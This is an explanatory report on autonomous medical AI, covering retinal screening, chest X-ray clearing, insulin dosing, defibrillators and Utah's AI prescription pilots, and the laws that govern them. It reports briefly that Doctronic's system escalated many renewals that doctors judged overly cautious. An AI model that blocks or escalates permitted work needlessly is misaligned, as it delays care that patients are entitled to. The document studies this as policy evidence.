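The main evidence came from a trial of 900 people at ten primary care sites, reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). Ordinary staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took more detailed images, which an independent centre graded. Among the 819 people with both results, the software detected 87.2% of those with the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity).

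The software missed 25 of the 198 people who had more than mild retinopathy, but it flagged all 16 with the most advanced form. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists examining the eye directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading standard. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the software, but the independent grading limits how much that interest could have affected the results.

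A test this narrow can miss other eye diseases. The software did not flag 13 people with signs that can indicate macular degeneration, or six with signs that can indicate glaucoma. It was not designed to look for either disease, but a patient who hears that the test found nothing may conclude that her eyes are healthy.

The software also depends on good photographs. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested it on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital and got no usable result for more than a third of them. Staff did not use eye drops to widen the pupils, which almost a quarter of the American participants had needed, and could not retake photographs that the software rejected. When the software gave a result, it overestimated the severity of the disease in 41.0% of patients and underestimated it in 4.8%. These figures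 don't show how often it would be wrong in an American practice, because many of the patients fell outside the American authorisation and grading "none" as "mild" would not lead to a referral.

A system that can't read a photograph should pass the patient to someone who can examine her. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes primary care sites that refer patients to a specialist after an unusable or positive result.

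Immediate results seem to help patients get care. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes a randomised trial in which every young person offered the AI test during a diabetes visit completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those who received a referral and education. Among those with abnormal results, 64% saw an eye specialist. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* combined six studies and found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to take up a referral after AI-assisted screening. However, most of the six also used the immediate result to encourage patients to attend, so the increase can't be attributed to the software alone.

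Despite this evidence, few Americans have had the test. Hutton (2024), in *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy*, reports that in a database of almost five million patients with diabetes, doctors used AI screening for 58 of every 100,000 patients in 2021 and 58.6 in 2023. Older remote screening, in which a person reads the images, nearly tripled over the same period. The database does not represent the whole country. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the maker says that more than 1,000 clinics have its software, though a clinic can own the software and seldom use it.

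By 2023 the software had a regulator's authorisation, a good trial, a billing code and a maker that accepted liability. This covers much of what clinicians ask for before they trust an autonomous system. The researchers Hutton cites blame its limited use on cost, lack of awareness and how hard it is to fit the test into a practice's routine. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid $45.75 for each test in 2023, according to Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*. So meeting clinicians' objections isn't enough for autonomous AI to spread, though it may be necessary.

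ChestLink, which has had European certification since 2022, does the reverse of the retinal software by acting alone only on normal results. According to Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, ChestLink reports and signs off adult chest X-rays that it finds normal and sends all the others to a radiologist. It can flag possible disease on those, but the radiologist writes the report.

ChestLink clears only the X-rays it rates as normal with high confidence, because the dangerous error is to clear one that shows disease. Radiologists therefore still have to read most X-rays. AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* describes a test on 1,529 X-rays from hospitals in the Copenhagen region. Radiologists judged 429 of them normal, and ChestLink cleared 120 of those, or 7.8% of all the X-rays.

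ChestLink's original maker, Oxipit, says the software can automate 15% to 40% of a department's daily reporting. The Copenhagen figure is lower partly because only 28% of the X-rays there were normal. If 80% had been normal and ChestLink had cleared the same share of them, it would have automated about 22% of the reports. In a Finnish study of 10,000 primary care X-rays, the software cleared 36.4% of the normal ones and missed no critical findings, according to an Oxipit press release (2022). The reported sensitivity was 99.8%, so ChestLink apparently did clear a few abnormal X-rays.

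Hospitals can introduce ChestLink in stages. Oxipit first runs it on a hospital's past X-rays, so the hospital can compare its decisions with the radiologists' reports before any patient depends on the software. Before certification, ChestLink had processed more than 500,000 images under supervision, according to HospiMedica's *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays without Radiologist Involvement*. Once it works alone, the department receives daily summaries of the cases it has reported, so radiologists remain in charge of the service without reading every image.

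### Treatment within someone else's diagnosis

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin every day, and the right dose changes with meals, exercise and illness. Automated insulin delivery connects a glucose sensor to a pump, and software adjusts the flow of insulin every few minutes. A clinician has already diagnosed the diabetes, prescribed the insulin and approved the settings, and with most systems the user still enters meals. The software can't switch the patient to a different drug.

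*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven randomised trials of AI in insulin treatment. None found an increase in severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), but the trials were short and mostly small. One tested a fully automated system on six adults for a week. The system kept their glucose in the target range 67.7% of the time without any information about meals. A trial of that size could easily miss a rare but fatal fault.

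In another of the seven trials, software recommended insulin doses for hospital patients in China, and doctors accepted 98.9% of its recommendations. These patients' blood sugar was in the target range 76.4% of the time, compared with 73.6% for patients whose doses senior specialists had chosen, so the advice was good whether or not the doctors read it carefully.

Insulin treatment for type 2 diabetes often fails because patients need frequent dose changes until their blood sugar is under control, but may see a clinician only every three to six months. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) tested a smart speaker that asked patients each day about their blood sugar and insulin, then told them what dose to take. Of the 32 adults in the study, all of whom needed to start long-acting insulin or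 change their dose, 16 used the speaker and 16 received ordinary care.

| Result over eight weeks | Voice assistant | Ordinary care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the best dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Average number of dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Patients with blood sugar under control | 81% | 25% |
| Episodes of mildly low blood sugar | 11 | 10 |

The assistant made very few medical judgements. Each patient's clinician chose the starting dose, the target range and the rules for changing the dose, and the software could only apply those rules. Nayak and colleagues say they did not design it to decide doses independently. Clinicians could also see the data as it came in, and they changed the instructions for four of the 16 patients.

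The result is therefore good evidence for frequent follow-up but only weak evidence for machine judgement. A nurse who phoned every morning and applied the same rules might have done as well, but the trial did not test this. Few health services could afford daily nurse calls for every patient, which is a good reason to use software. The participants may also have been unusually willing, since the researchers screened 330 people to find these 32.

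### From a finding straight to treatment

Public defibrillators go from diagnosis to treatment in seconds. A bystander sticks two pads to the chest of someone who has collapsed, doesn't respond and isn't breathing normally. The device reads the heart's electrical rhythm and checks for the two kinds that a shock can correct. The main one is ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. If the device finds either, a semi-automatic model tells the bystander to press a button to give the shock, while a fully automatic one warns everyone to stand clear and gives the shock itself. If the device finds neither, it won't give a shock, even if the bystander wants one.

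Most bystanders who press a defibrillator's shock button are hardly reviewing its diagnosis, because they couldn't interpret the heart rhythm even if they saw it. The manufacturer decides in advance which rhythms the device will shock, and the ambulance crew takes over when it arrives.

There is good evidence that giving trained volunteers defibrillators saves lives. The Public Access Defibrillation Trial, published in 2004, trained volunteers at hundreds of North American sites to give cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), and also gave them defibrillators at half of the sites. At the sites with defibrillators, 30 of 128 people whose hearts had stopped survived, compared with 15 of 107 at the other sites.

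Letting an automated defibrillator go straight from diagnosis to treatment is easy to justify because a person in ventricular fibrillation will die without a shock, and the chance of survival falls by roughly 7% to 10% for every minute without CPR or a shock. The patient is unconscious, so nobody can ask for consent. Even so, under the American Heart Association's standard, the device should withhold a shock from more than 99% of people with a normal rhythm, which protects someone who has only fainted.

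daGOAT, a system tested at a hospital in Tianjin, China, connects a prediction to a drug. After a transplant of blood-forming cells, the donor's immune cells can attack the patient's body. This is graft-versus-host disease, and severe cases can be fatal. The drug ruxolitinib can help to prevent it by damping down the immune system, but it can also leave the patient with too few blood cells.

*Physician-complementing artificial intelligence in haematology* (Chen and Gale, 2026) reports that the software estimated each patient's risk from more than 140 clinical measurements that changed over time. BiotechHunter's *Prevention of Severe Acute Graft-versus-host Disease in Adult Patients* lists 115 people enrolled in the trial. Patients at high predicted risk were to receive 5 mg of ruxolitinib twice a day, and those at moderate risk 2.5 mg. The researchers had therefore chosen the drug and doses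 beforehand, along with rules for reducing or stopping treatment if a patient's blood counts fell too low, and the software contributed only the risk estimate.

Doctors could change or decline any prescription, but Chen and Gale, who both worked on the trial, report that most doctors and patients agreed to let the AI prescribe. According to Syfrah's copy of the registration, the trial took place at one hospital without random allocation, so it can't establish whether patients had less severe disease than they would have if doctors had chosen who received the drug.

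*The Clinician's Veto* describes daGOAT as the only published prospective trial of autonomous AI prescribing that its researchers know of. But a prescription that a doctor can stop in advance is close to one that needs approval. Chen and Gale themselves describe AI as a co-pilot, and say that current rules in most places require doctors to approve its recommendations.

They also give a reason to doubt how much such a veto protects patients. In an earlier study, cancer specialists said they needed 15 facts about a patient to decide on a treatment, but their recommendations depended on only three or four. A doctor who can't weigh 140 measurements can't really check a prediction based on them, but can still notice something missing from the software's data, such as a patient's refusal to take another tablet.

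### What a general medical agent lacks

*Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary in a radiology journal, argues that autonomy suits low-risk, high-volume classification and not high-stakes decisions with many parts. ChestLink fits this description, but defibrillators don't, because few decisions have higher stakes than theirs. How many parts a decision has seems to matter more than its stakes. The table compares these machines with an agent that has to handle any problem a patient brings.

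| Machine | Question it answers | When an error is likely to show | Cost of waiting for a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal software | Is there more than mild retinopathy? | Perhaps at the next screening, a year later | Loss of sight, over months or years |
| ChestLink | Is this X-ray clearly normal? | Perhaps when the patient gets worse | Slower reports for everyone |
| Insulin software | How much insulin should the patient have now? | Within minutes or days | Weeks or months of high blood sugar |
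| Public defibrillator | Would a shock correct this rhythm? | At the next rhythm check, about two minutes later | Death within minutes |
| daGOAT | How likely is severe graft-versus-host disease? | Over several weeks | A severe and sometimes fatal illness |
| General agent, for a woman with burning urination | What is wrong with her, and what should she take? | Within two or three days, if anyone asks her | Usually another day or two of pain |

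The biggest difference is that a person narrows the question before these machines start. A doctor has diagnosed diabetes before the insulin software starts, and a bystander has found someone who isn't breathing normally before the defibrillator reads the heart rhythm. The woman's agent must tell a bladder infection from a kidney infection by itself.

Machines whose errors show quickly are also allowed to do more. Insulin software and defibrillators can treat patients because they soon get another reading and can adjust to it. A mistake by the retinal software or ChestLink may go unnoticed for months, or forever, and neither can order treatment. daGOAT chose treatment even though feedback was slow, but doctors could overrule it. A general agent that prescribed and then closed the case would treat patients without any feedback.

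Even if the agent did follow up, the woman's recovery would be a less reliable measure than blood sugar. Cystitis often clears up without antibiotics, so she could get better after a wrong diagnosis or an unnecessary drug. A general agent is also harder to test because it handles many conditions. The retinal trial needed 900 people to test one question, so testing an agent equally thoroughly on a hundred conditions would take 90,000. The developer might replace the underlying model before the tests were finished, whereas Abràmoff and colleagues tested a version that nobody could change during the trial.

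Limits on what the machine can prescribe are easier to set. A language model can name any drug, but a service can program its ordering system to accept only nitrofurantoin, at one dose, for women within a certain age range who have had a recent kidney test. The harm from delay depends on how soon the woman could otherwise get care. If she could see a pharmacist this afternoon, an autonomous agent would help her very little, but if the nearest appointment is a week away, it could spare her days of pain and perhaps a kidney infection.

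Joining many narrow machines may not produce a safe general one. *Beyond autonomy* describes a Stanford study in which researchers chose the best available AI agent for each part of a diagnosis. Together, these agents diagnosed 67.7% of cases correctly, while a system of individually weaker agents that worked together better reached 77.4%. So even if a history-taking agent, a diagnostic agent and a prescribing agent each perform well alone, the three may not be safe when used in sequence.

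An agent that only renews prescriptions avoids some of these problems because, like the insulin assistant, it works within a clinician's earlier decision. But when it renews blood pressure tablets, it has no daily reading to use unless the patient takes one.

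## What happened when Utah let AI renew and then start prescriptions?

In Utah's first results, doctors usually agreed with an AI system about which prescriptions to renew. A doctor approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the results don't show that the system is safe on its own. In October 2026 the state also let another company's system diagnose acne and choose the patient's first drug, with doctors checking its early cases in the same way.

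### How the Doctronic pilot works

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can set aside a state rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The aim is to find out whether the rule should change. The office's first medical agreement was with Doctronic, whose prescription renewal service went live in January 2026.

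Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which both sides signed in October 2025, lets the company's AI system renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The list of permitted drugs has 192 entries, including vitamin D, blood pressure tablets, contraceptives, antidepressants and blood thinners. The system may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The man who has taken blood pressure tablets for years could therefore use it, but the woman with cystitis couldn't.

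He would first create an account, prove his identity and photograph his pill bottle. The system would then check Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, and pass his case to a clinician if it found a newer prescription with a different dose. Otherwise it would ask him how well the tablets were working and whether he had any side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illnesses or blood tests to report. If his answers fitted clinical guidelines, it would send the renewal to his pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives the price as $4.

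The man could ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist could refer the order to one of Doctronic's doctors. After a limited number of renewals, the man would have to see a clinician in person or remotely. The agreement leaves that number to the accepted standard of care for each drug. The limit partly addresses the fear that patients on automatic renewals would go for years without anyone noticing a problem.

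Doctors review less as the pilot goes on:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the system has issued it |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that only 10% of cases are checked in phase two, but the agreement requires doctors to review every case in that phase.

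The state later made it harder to leave phase one. Doctronic now has to complete 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs before that group can advance, and the office has to approve the move. Under the earlier rule, 250 renewals of vitamins and blood pressure tablets could have qualified the system to renew blood thinners without prior approval. If the groups match the nine classes in the drug list, doctors will have to check 2,250 prescriptions before all nine can advance.

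The agreement names the measures Doctronic must report, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no score the system must reach. Under the agreement, the state promised not to treat the renewals as unlicensed practice. It also promised not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor who relied on the AI, never dealt with the patient, and was involved in the renewal only as the named prescriber.

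That second promise weakens one of the pilot's main assurances. In its answers to the public, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that a physician's name on each order puts "an accountable practitioner" behind it. An injured patient can still sue, but the state has agreed not to discipline the doctor solely for having their name on the order. This is fair to the doctor, who might otherwise take the blame for hundreds of decisions by software, but it means the name protects the patient less than it appears to. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello of Stanford criticized the contract in *JAMA Health Forum* for being unclear about how far Doctronic would be accountable if the system's errors injured patients.

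### The first five months

In May 2026 Utah published results from the first five months, all from phase one. The AI system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor, for instance because the patient needed new blood tests. The table converts the published percentages into numbers per 1,000 requests.

| What the system did | What the first doctor thought | Requests per 1,000 |
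|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Agreed that it should | 193 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Thought it overly cautious | 87 |

The first doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. With escalated cases included, doctors agreed with what the system did about 85% of the time.

Fierce Healthcare also reports a 97% approval rate, which counts every renewal that either of two doctors approved. The second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had not approved, so the second review could raise the rate but not lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed the approved renewals and questioned 9% of them, both doctors would have approved only about 83% of all renewals.

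Still, the second doctors agreed with the system in about two-thirds of the disputed renewals, so some of the disagreement reflects differences between doctors that would exist without AI.

All the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company needs good agreement rates to move to the next phase. The state's AI office has started an independent review, but its published answers about the pilots, which run up to October 2026, include no findings from it. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. Phase one was originally meant to cover 250 patients, so the total was probably in the hundreds.

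Even a large sample reviewed by independent doctors would not settle the main safety question, because the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Anything missing from that information could mislead both the doctor and the AI. The reviewers also knew what the AI had recommended, which may have made them more likely to agree.

Agreement also doesn't measure what happens to patients, and the results don't show whether their blood pressure stayed under control, whether they took their tablets more regularly or whether they did better than people who renewed through a surgery. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that obstacles such as running out of refills or being unable to afford a drug account for about 30% of the problem of people not taking their medicines. Faster renewals could plausibly reduce that problem, but the pilot has not yet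 measured whether they do.

After about three months, an update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no robust evidence of benefit yet, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service and help in several languages. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic rated the risk in disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. An outside security test found weaknesses that someone might exploit by deliberately misusing the system, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The lack of incidents is reassuring about the pilot as a whole but gives little information about the AI alone, because a doctor had the chance to stop every bad renewal.

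The 87 overly cautious escalations per 1,000 requests are the most useful result for deciding what to change. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. If the system can't distinguish those 87 cases from the 193 that did need a doctor, tuning it this way will also make it approve some of the 193. The state said it was in no hurry to reduce overcaution.

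### Is every renewal a new decision?

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that "each refill requires reassessment and clinical decision-making", because a doctor may need to adjust the dose or may find a side effect, a new interaction or a drug that has stopped working. Patients who keep renewing without reassessment could spend years on the wrong treatment. The board also complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the service went live.

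The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that practising doctors had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. They pointed out that a physician was approving every renewal in phase one. In a footnote, they told the board that it should have agreed on such a letter in a public meeting.

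The complaint about consultation has largely been settled. The board and the AI office now have a joint working group, and the office concedes in its published answers that the board is well placed to notice when oversight is inadequate.

The reply was a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, since doctors were still making the final decision, but it did not answer concerns about phases two and three, when they would stop doing so. Officials defend those later phases by arguing that the system itself reassesses the patient, asking about side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. On renewals, then, the two sides agree that someone or something must reassess the patient, but disagree about whether software can do it well enough.

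Ordinary renewals often fall short of the board's description. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), issued on 6 May, describes clinicians working through queues of requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill of many drugs, typically for 30 days, without the prescriber's permission. If the man's tablets run out on a Friday evening, his pharmacist may renew them after checking only the pharmacy's own records.

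The memorandum acknowledges that this comparison has limits. The pharmacist may know the man, and a doctor in an emergency department can examine him. A patient's history also matters most in long-term illness. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but a doctor's notes might show that she has become pregnant, developed kidney disease or been told to stop a drug that still looks active in the prescription record.

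The office considered three ways to deal with the missing records:

| Option | What Doctronic would have to do |
|---|---|
| A | Obtain the patient's medical record, or hold a free remote appointment, before renewing |
| B | Recommend one or the other, and record why a patient declines |
| C | Carry on as before |

It chose option B, mainly because it thought option A would make little difference to safety and would exclude people who have no regular doctor. By one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. But option A would have let those people qualify through a free appointment, so it would have excluded only those who refused the appointment.

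The claim about safety is also weaker than it looks. One reason the office gave was that doctors approve every renewal in phase one, but they will stop doing so if the pilot succeeds. Another was that the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum proposes that Doctronic have current laboratory results on file before renewing three drugs that prevent blood clots, and a recent blood test for patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic. The office evidently thought that renewing those drugs, at least, required more than a conversation and a list of past prescriptions.

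The memorandum also proposed that, before renewing any of the three anti-clotting drugs, the system ask about signs of bleeding and planned operations, and pass the case to a doctor if the patient answered yes to any question. The patient would also have to see a physician after about 90 days. The system would never automatically renew short courses of steroids, and flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, would come off the list.

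Flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in some headache tablets, have since been removed. In its published answers, the state doesn't say whether Doctronic has adopted the other drug limits, but it does say that companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability and must have insurance or set aside their own funds for claims. The memorandum had objected to Doctronic's disclaimer of liability and to a clause limiting some claims to the greater of $200 or six months of fees.

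These changes make the pilot safer than the one the board first objected to, but they don't meet the conditions in the American College of Physicians' June letter. The College wanted more than high agreement with doctors, and most of what Utah has published is evidence of agreement.

### Renewing psychiatric drugs

Utah's second prescribing pilot, run by Legion Health, covers fewer drugs than the first, but its patients may be at greater risk. Its AI system renews long-term psychiatric medicines such as common antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care, and a depressed patient who runs out of tablets can deteriorate while waiting for an appointment.

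The system is not allowed to renew antipsychotics, benzodiazepines or any controlled substance. It must pass a patient to a human clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks. These safeguards depend on what the patient tells it. A patient might hide suicidal thoughts from a doctor too, but a doctor who sees or hears her has other ways of noticing them.

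Urgent cases must also reach a clinician quickly. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that they should reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours. If that means three eight-hour working days, it is far too slow for a patient who may be suicidal, who would need to be sent to emergency help at once.

Legion has to reach fixed scores before doctors reduce their checks, which is an improvement on the Doctronic agreement. A physician reviews the first 250 requests before the system acts and must agree with it in more than 98% of them, so there can be at most four disagreements. Doctors review the next 1,000 after the system has acted, and more than 99% must match, so there can be at most nine disagreements. After that, they check a random sample each month.

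Doctronic's early results would have failed the first of these tests by a wide margin if Legion's reviewers count agreement the same way. Even the generous figure of 97% would have fallen short. Legion's task may be easier because it handles a small group of similar drugs. But a strict target gives reviewers a reason to overlook doubtful cases if their employer wants to pass, so the score will be more convincing if outsiders check it.

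### From renewal to first prescription

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health announced the first American pilot in which an AI system can issue an initial prescription. The system treats mild to moderate acne in adults. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy calls this a "care pathway" pilot, in which the system assesses the patient, decides how severe the condition is and recommends a treatment. Once doctors stop approving each order in advance, the system will prescribe on the basis of its own diagnosis, the step that clinicians in *The Clinician's Veto* were least willing to allow.

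Patients pay $4.99 for a subscription, answer questions about their health and family history, and upload photographs of their face in different lighting, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The system analyses the photographs and picks a treatment only from routes the company has approved in advance, so it can't invent a prescription. It then checks in with the patient every week, and anyone who isn't improving goes to a clinician.

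The permitted drugs are creams and gels such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The system is not allowed to prescribe tablets, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. It must also turn away or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne.

The state and the company plan three stages:

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' checks |
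|---|---|---|
| One | The first 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before it goes out |
| Two | About 500 more | Physicians review prescriptions each week, after the system has issued them |
| Three | Later patients | Physicians review at least 10% each month |

The patient numbers come from the company, and the details of the checks come from the state's published answers. ASCO AI in Oncology describes a somewhat different plan, with one physician in stage one, daily reviews in stage two and a weekly sample in stage three. A patient given the wrong cream could use it for six more days under weekly review than under daily review.

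To leave stage one, the system must match physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time and never miss a case that it should have stopped. The state says that starting a treatment deserves more scrutiny than renewing one, and it requires a second physician. Yet its agreement target is lower than the 98% that Legion must exceed for renewals. Nolla claims that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, so by the company's own figures, the system could meet the agreement target before the pilot began. The rule about missed stops may be harder to meet, and it bears more directly on safety.

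Acne is a sensible place to start because a wrong cream usually does little lasting damage, the patient can see whether the treatment is working, and the system can find out at the weekly check-in. Acne treatment therefore shares several of the features that make insulin software and other narrow machines safer. The main one missing is a prior diagnosis, so the system has to recognise when a rash isn't acne.

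The same reasoning is less reassuring about Nolla's possible expansion. Zaid Fadul, its chief medical adviser, told KSL that he hopes to treat patients from the age of 13 and sees promise in treating conditions such as influenza and urinary tract infections. The woman with burning urination could then consult an agent of this kind. If she had a kidney infection and the agent mistook it for cystitis, she would have no visible sign of the error, and a weekly check would come too late.

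Mello warned about this kind of expansion in her commentary on the Doctronic pilot. She argued that once a system is in use, its owner may be able to change it considerably without the scrutiny it first received. Utah has some protection against this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits Nolla to the services in its approved proposal and requires all the parties to sign any amendment. New proposals will also go to outside evaluators.

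That agreement reflects another lesson from the Doctronic dispute. Nolla's terms of service may not limit the company's liability for harm caused by the system's output, and the office must see the terms before the service starts. Nolla may not sell patients' data, but it may advertise particular products to patients if it labels the advertisements and discloses any sponsorship. Disclosure is a fairly weak protection when the agent also chooses treatments, since a patient may not be able to tell whether a sponsored cream is the best one for her.

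### How people reacted, and where the pilots stand

Zach Boyd, who runs the state's AI office, defends the pilots as a response to long waits, high prices and a shortage of health workers. Fadul thinks that dermatologists who see fewer routine acne cases will have more time for melanoma. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have become involved in the programme.

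Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission before the pilot began. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled no plan to intervene in the renewal programme. That removes an immediate obstacle, but it doesn't mean the FDA has found the system safe, and the agency could still decide to intervene.

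News reports have made the pilots sound more independent than they are. Nolla's patients don't have to visit a doctor, as Vohnoutka (2026) correctly reports in *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State*, published on 4 November, but the first 100 still need a doctor's approval. Utah has approved two more pilots, one for renewals by August AI and one for pelvic floor exercises by Expect Fitness, but neither had begun by early October.

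Doctronic's first 12 months ended that same month. The state can extend a pilot by up to two more years, but according to its published answers, any extension is still to be decided. Without one, Doctronic would lose its exemption, and a clinician would again have to authorise each renewal.

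## What rules could set the line, and what evidence would justify moving it?

Lawmakers could permanently decide who may prescribe, or regulators could let each AI system do more as evidence of its safety grows. Most existing rules take the first approach. The second needs far more evidence than Utah's pilots will have when doctors stop approving orders in advance. To show that an agent seriously harms fewer than one patient in 10,000, its owner would need about 30,000 cases with no serious harm. The first stage of each Utah pilot covers at most 250 cases of one kind.

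### What the law allows

Under American federal law, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only if a licensed practitioner has ordered it. The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (H.R. 238; U.S. Congress, 2025) would let AI count as such a practitioner. PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview* lists two conditions: state law must authorise the system to prescribe, and the FDA must have approved, cleared or authorised it.

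The bill doesn't distinguish renewals from initial prescriptions, or vitamin D from blood thinners, so each state would have to draw those lines itself. It also accepts FDA 510(k) clearance, which is for devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A company can often get that clearance without a trial that measures patient outcomes.

David Schweikert, a Republican from Arizona, introduced the bill in January 2025, and the House sent it to a committee the same day. As of April 2026, LegisLetter's *H.R. 238* listed no cosponsors and no further action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it passes first.

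Another American line comes from federal device law, which since 2016 has exempted some software that advises clinicians. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that, under guidance updated in January 2026, the FDA considers whether the software supports or replaces a professional's judgement, and whether the professional can independently review the basis for its advice. Software that suggests nitrofurantoin to a GP, alongside the guideline and the patient's answers, could qualify for the exemption. An agent that sends the order itself could not, though its maker could still ask the FDA to authorise it as a device. This line's weakness is that a doctor who could check the advice may not do so.

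China's rules are the strictest. The National Health Commission's 2022 trial rules for online care require the treating doctor to write each prescription personally and forbid using AI to generate prescriptions automatically. Read literally, they ban even the automatic renewal of blood pressure tablets, however accurate the software is. The rules cover online care, so they don't obviously apply to hospital projects such as daGOAT, the Tianjin system for transplant patients.

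The European Union's 2024 AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs independent assessment. Makers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, guard against automation bias, override their output and stop them. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the right training. The Act doesn't clearly require a clinician to approve each order, so a medical director who monitors an agent and can switch it off might satisfy it.

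The Act originally set August 2027 as the start date for these duties in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028, and a month later it proposed that most of them should no longer apply directly to medical devices. EU law on cross-border care is a more immediate obstacle to an AI prescriber, because it defines a prescription as something issued by a member of a regulated health profession.

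| Rule | What an AI agent could do without a clinician approving each case | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy Technology Act (US) | Prescribe, if a state and the FDA have both authorised it | In committee, and about to lapse |
| FDA decision-support guidance (US) | Nothing new, since the exemption covers only advice that a professional can check | Current |
| Online care rules (China) | Nothing that involves generating a prescription | In force on a trial basis since 2022 |
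| AI Act (EU) | Possibly diagnose, if trained people oversee the system and can stop it | Law, but these duties do not yet apply to medical devices |

These rules don't explain how a system could earn more freedom by performing well. The FDA began to consider that question in August 2026.

### The FDA's two axes

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, not guidance. It proposes no policy change and leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to carry out its ideas. Its risk grid rates systems by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could cause. The higher a system rates on these two measures, the more evidence its maker might have to produce.

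Software that only gives advice can still rank high on the grid. According to Innolitics, the FDA puts a suggestion of hydrocortisone for poison ivy low on the grid, but puts advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or how to change an insulin dose, near the top. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that advice becomes more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it avoids words like "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not change this. The FDA is also considering whether software for patients carries more risk than software for clinicians, because patients are less able to judge its answers.

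The FDA has not placed the three cases below on its grid, but its examples suggest roughly where they belong.

| Case | How independently the system acts | Harm if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An agent diagnoses cystitis and orders nitrofurantoin | Fully | Usually limited, but severe if the woman has a kidney infection |
| An agent renews a man's blood pressure tablets | Fully | Usually limited for a month's supply, but greater if the tablets are damaging his kidneys |
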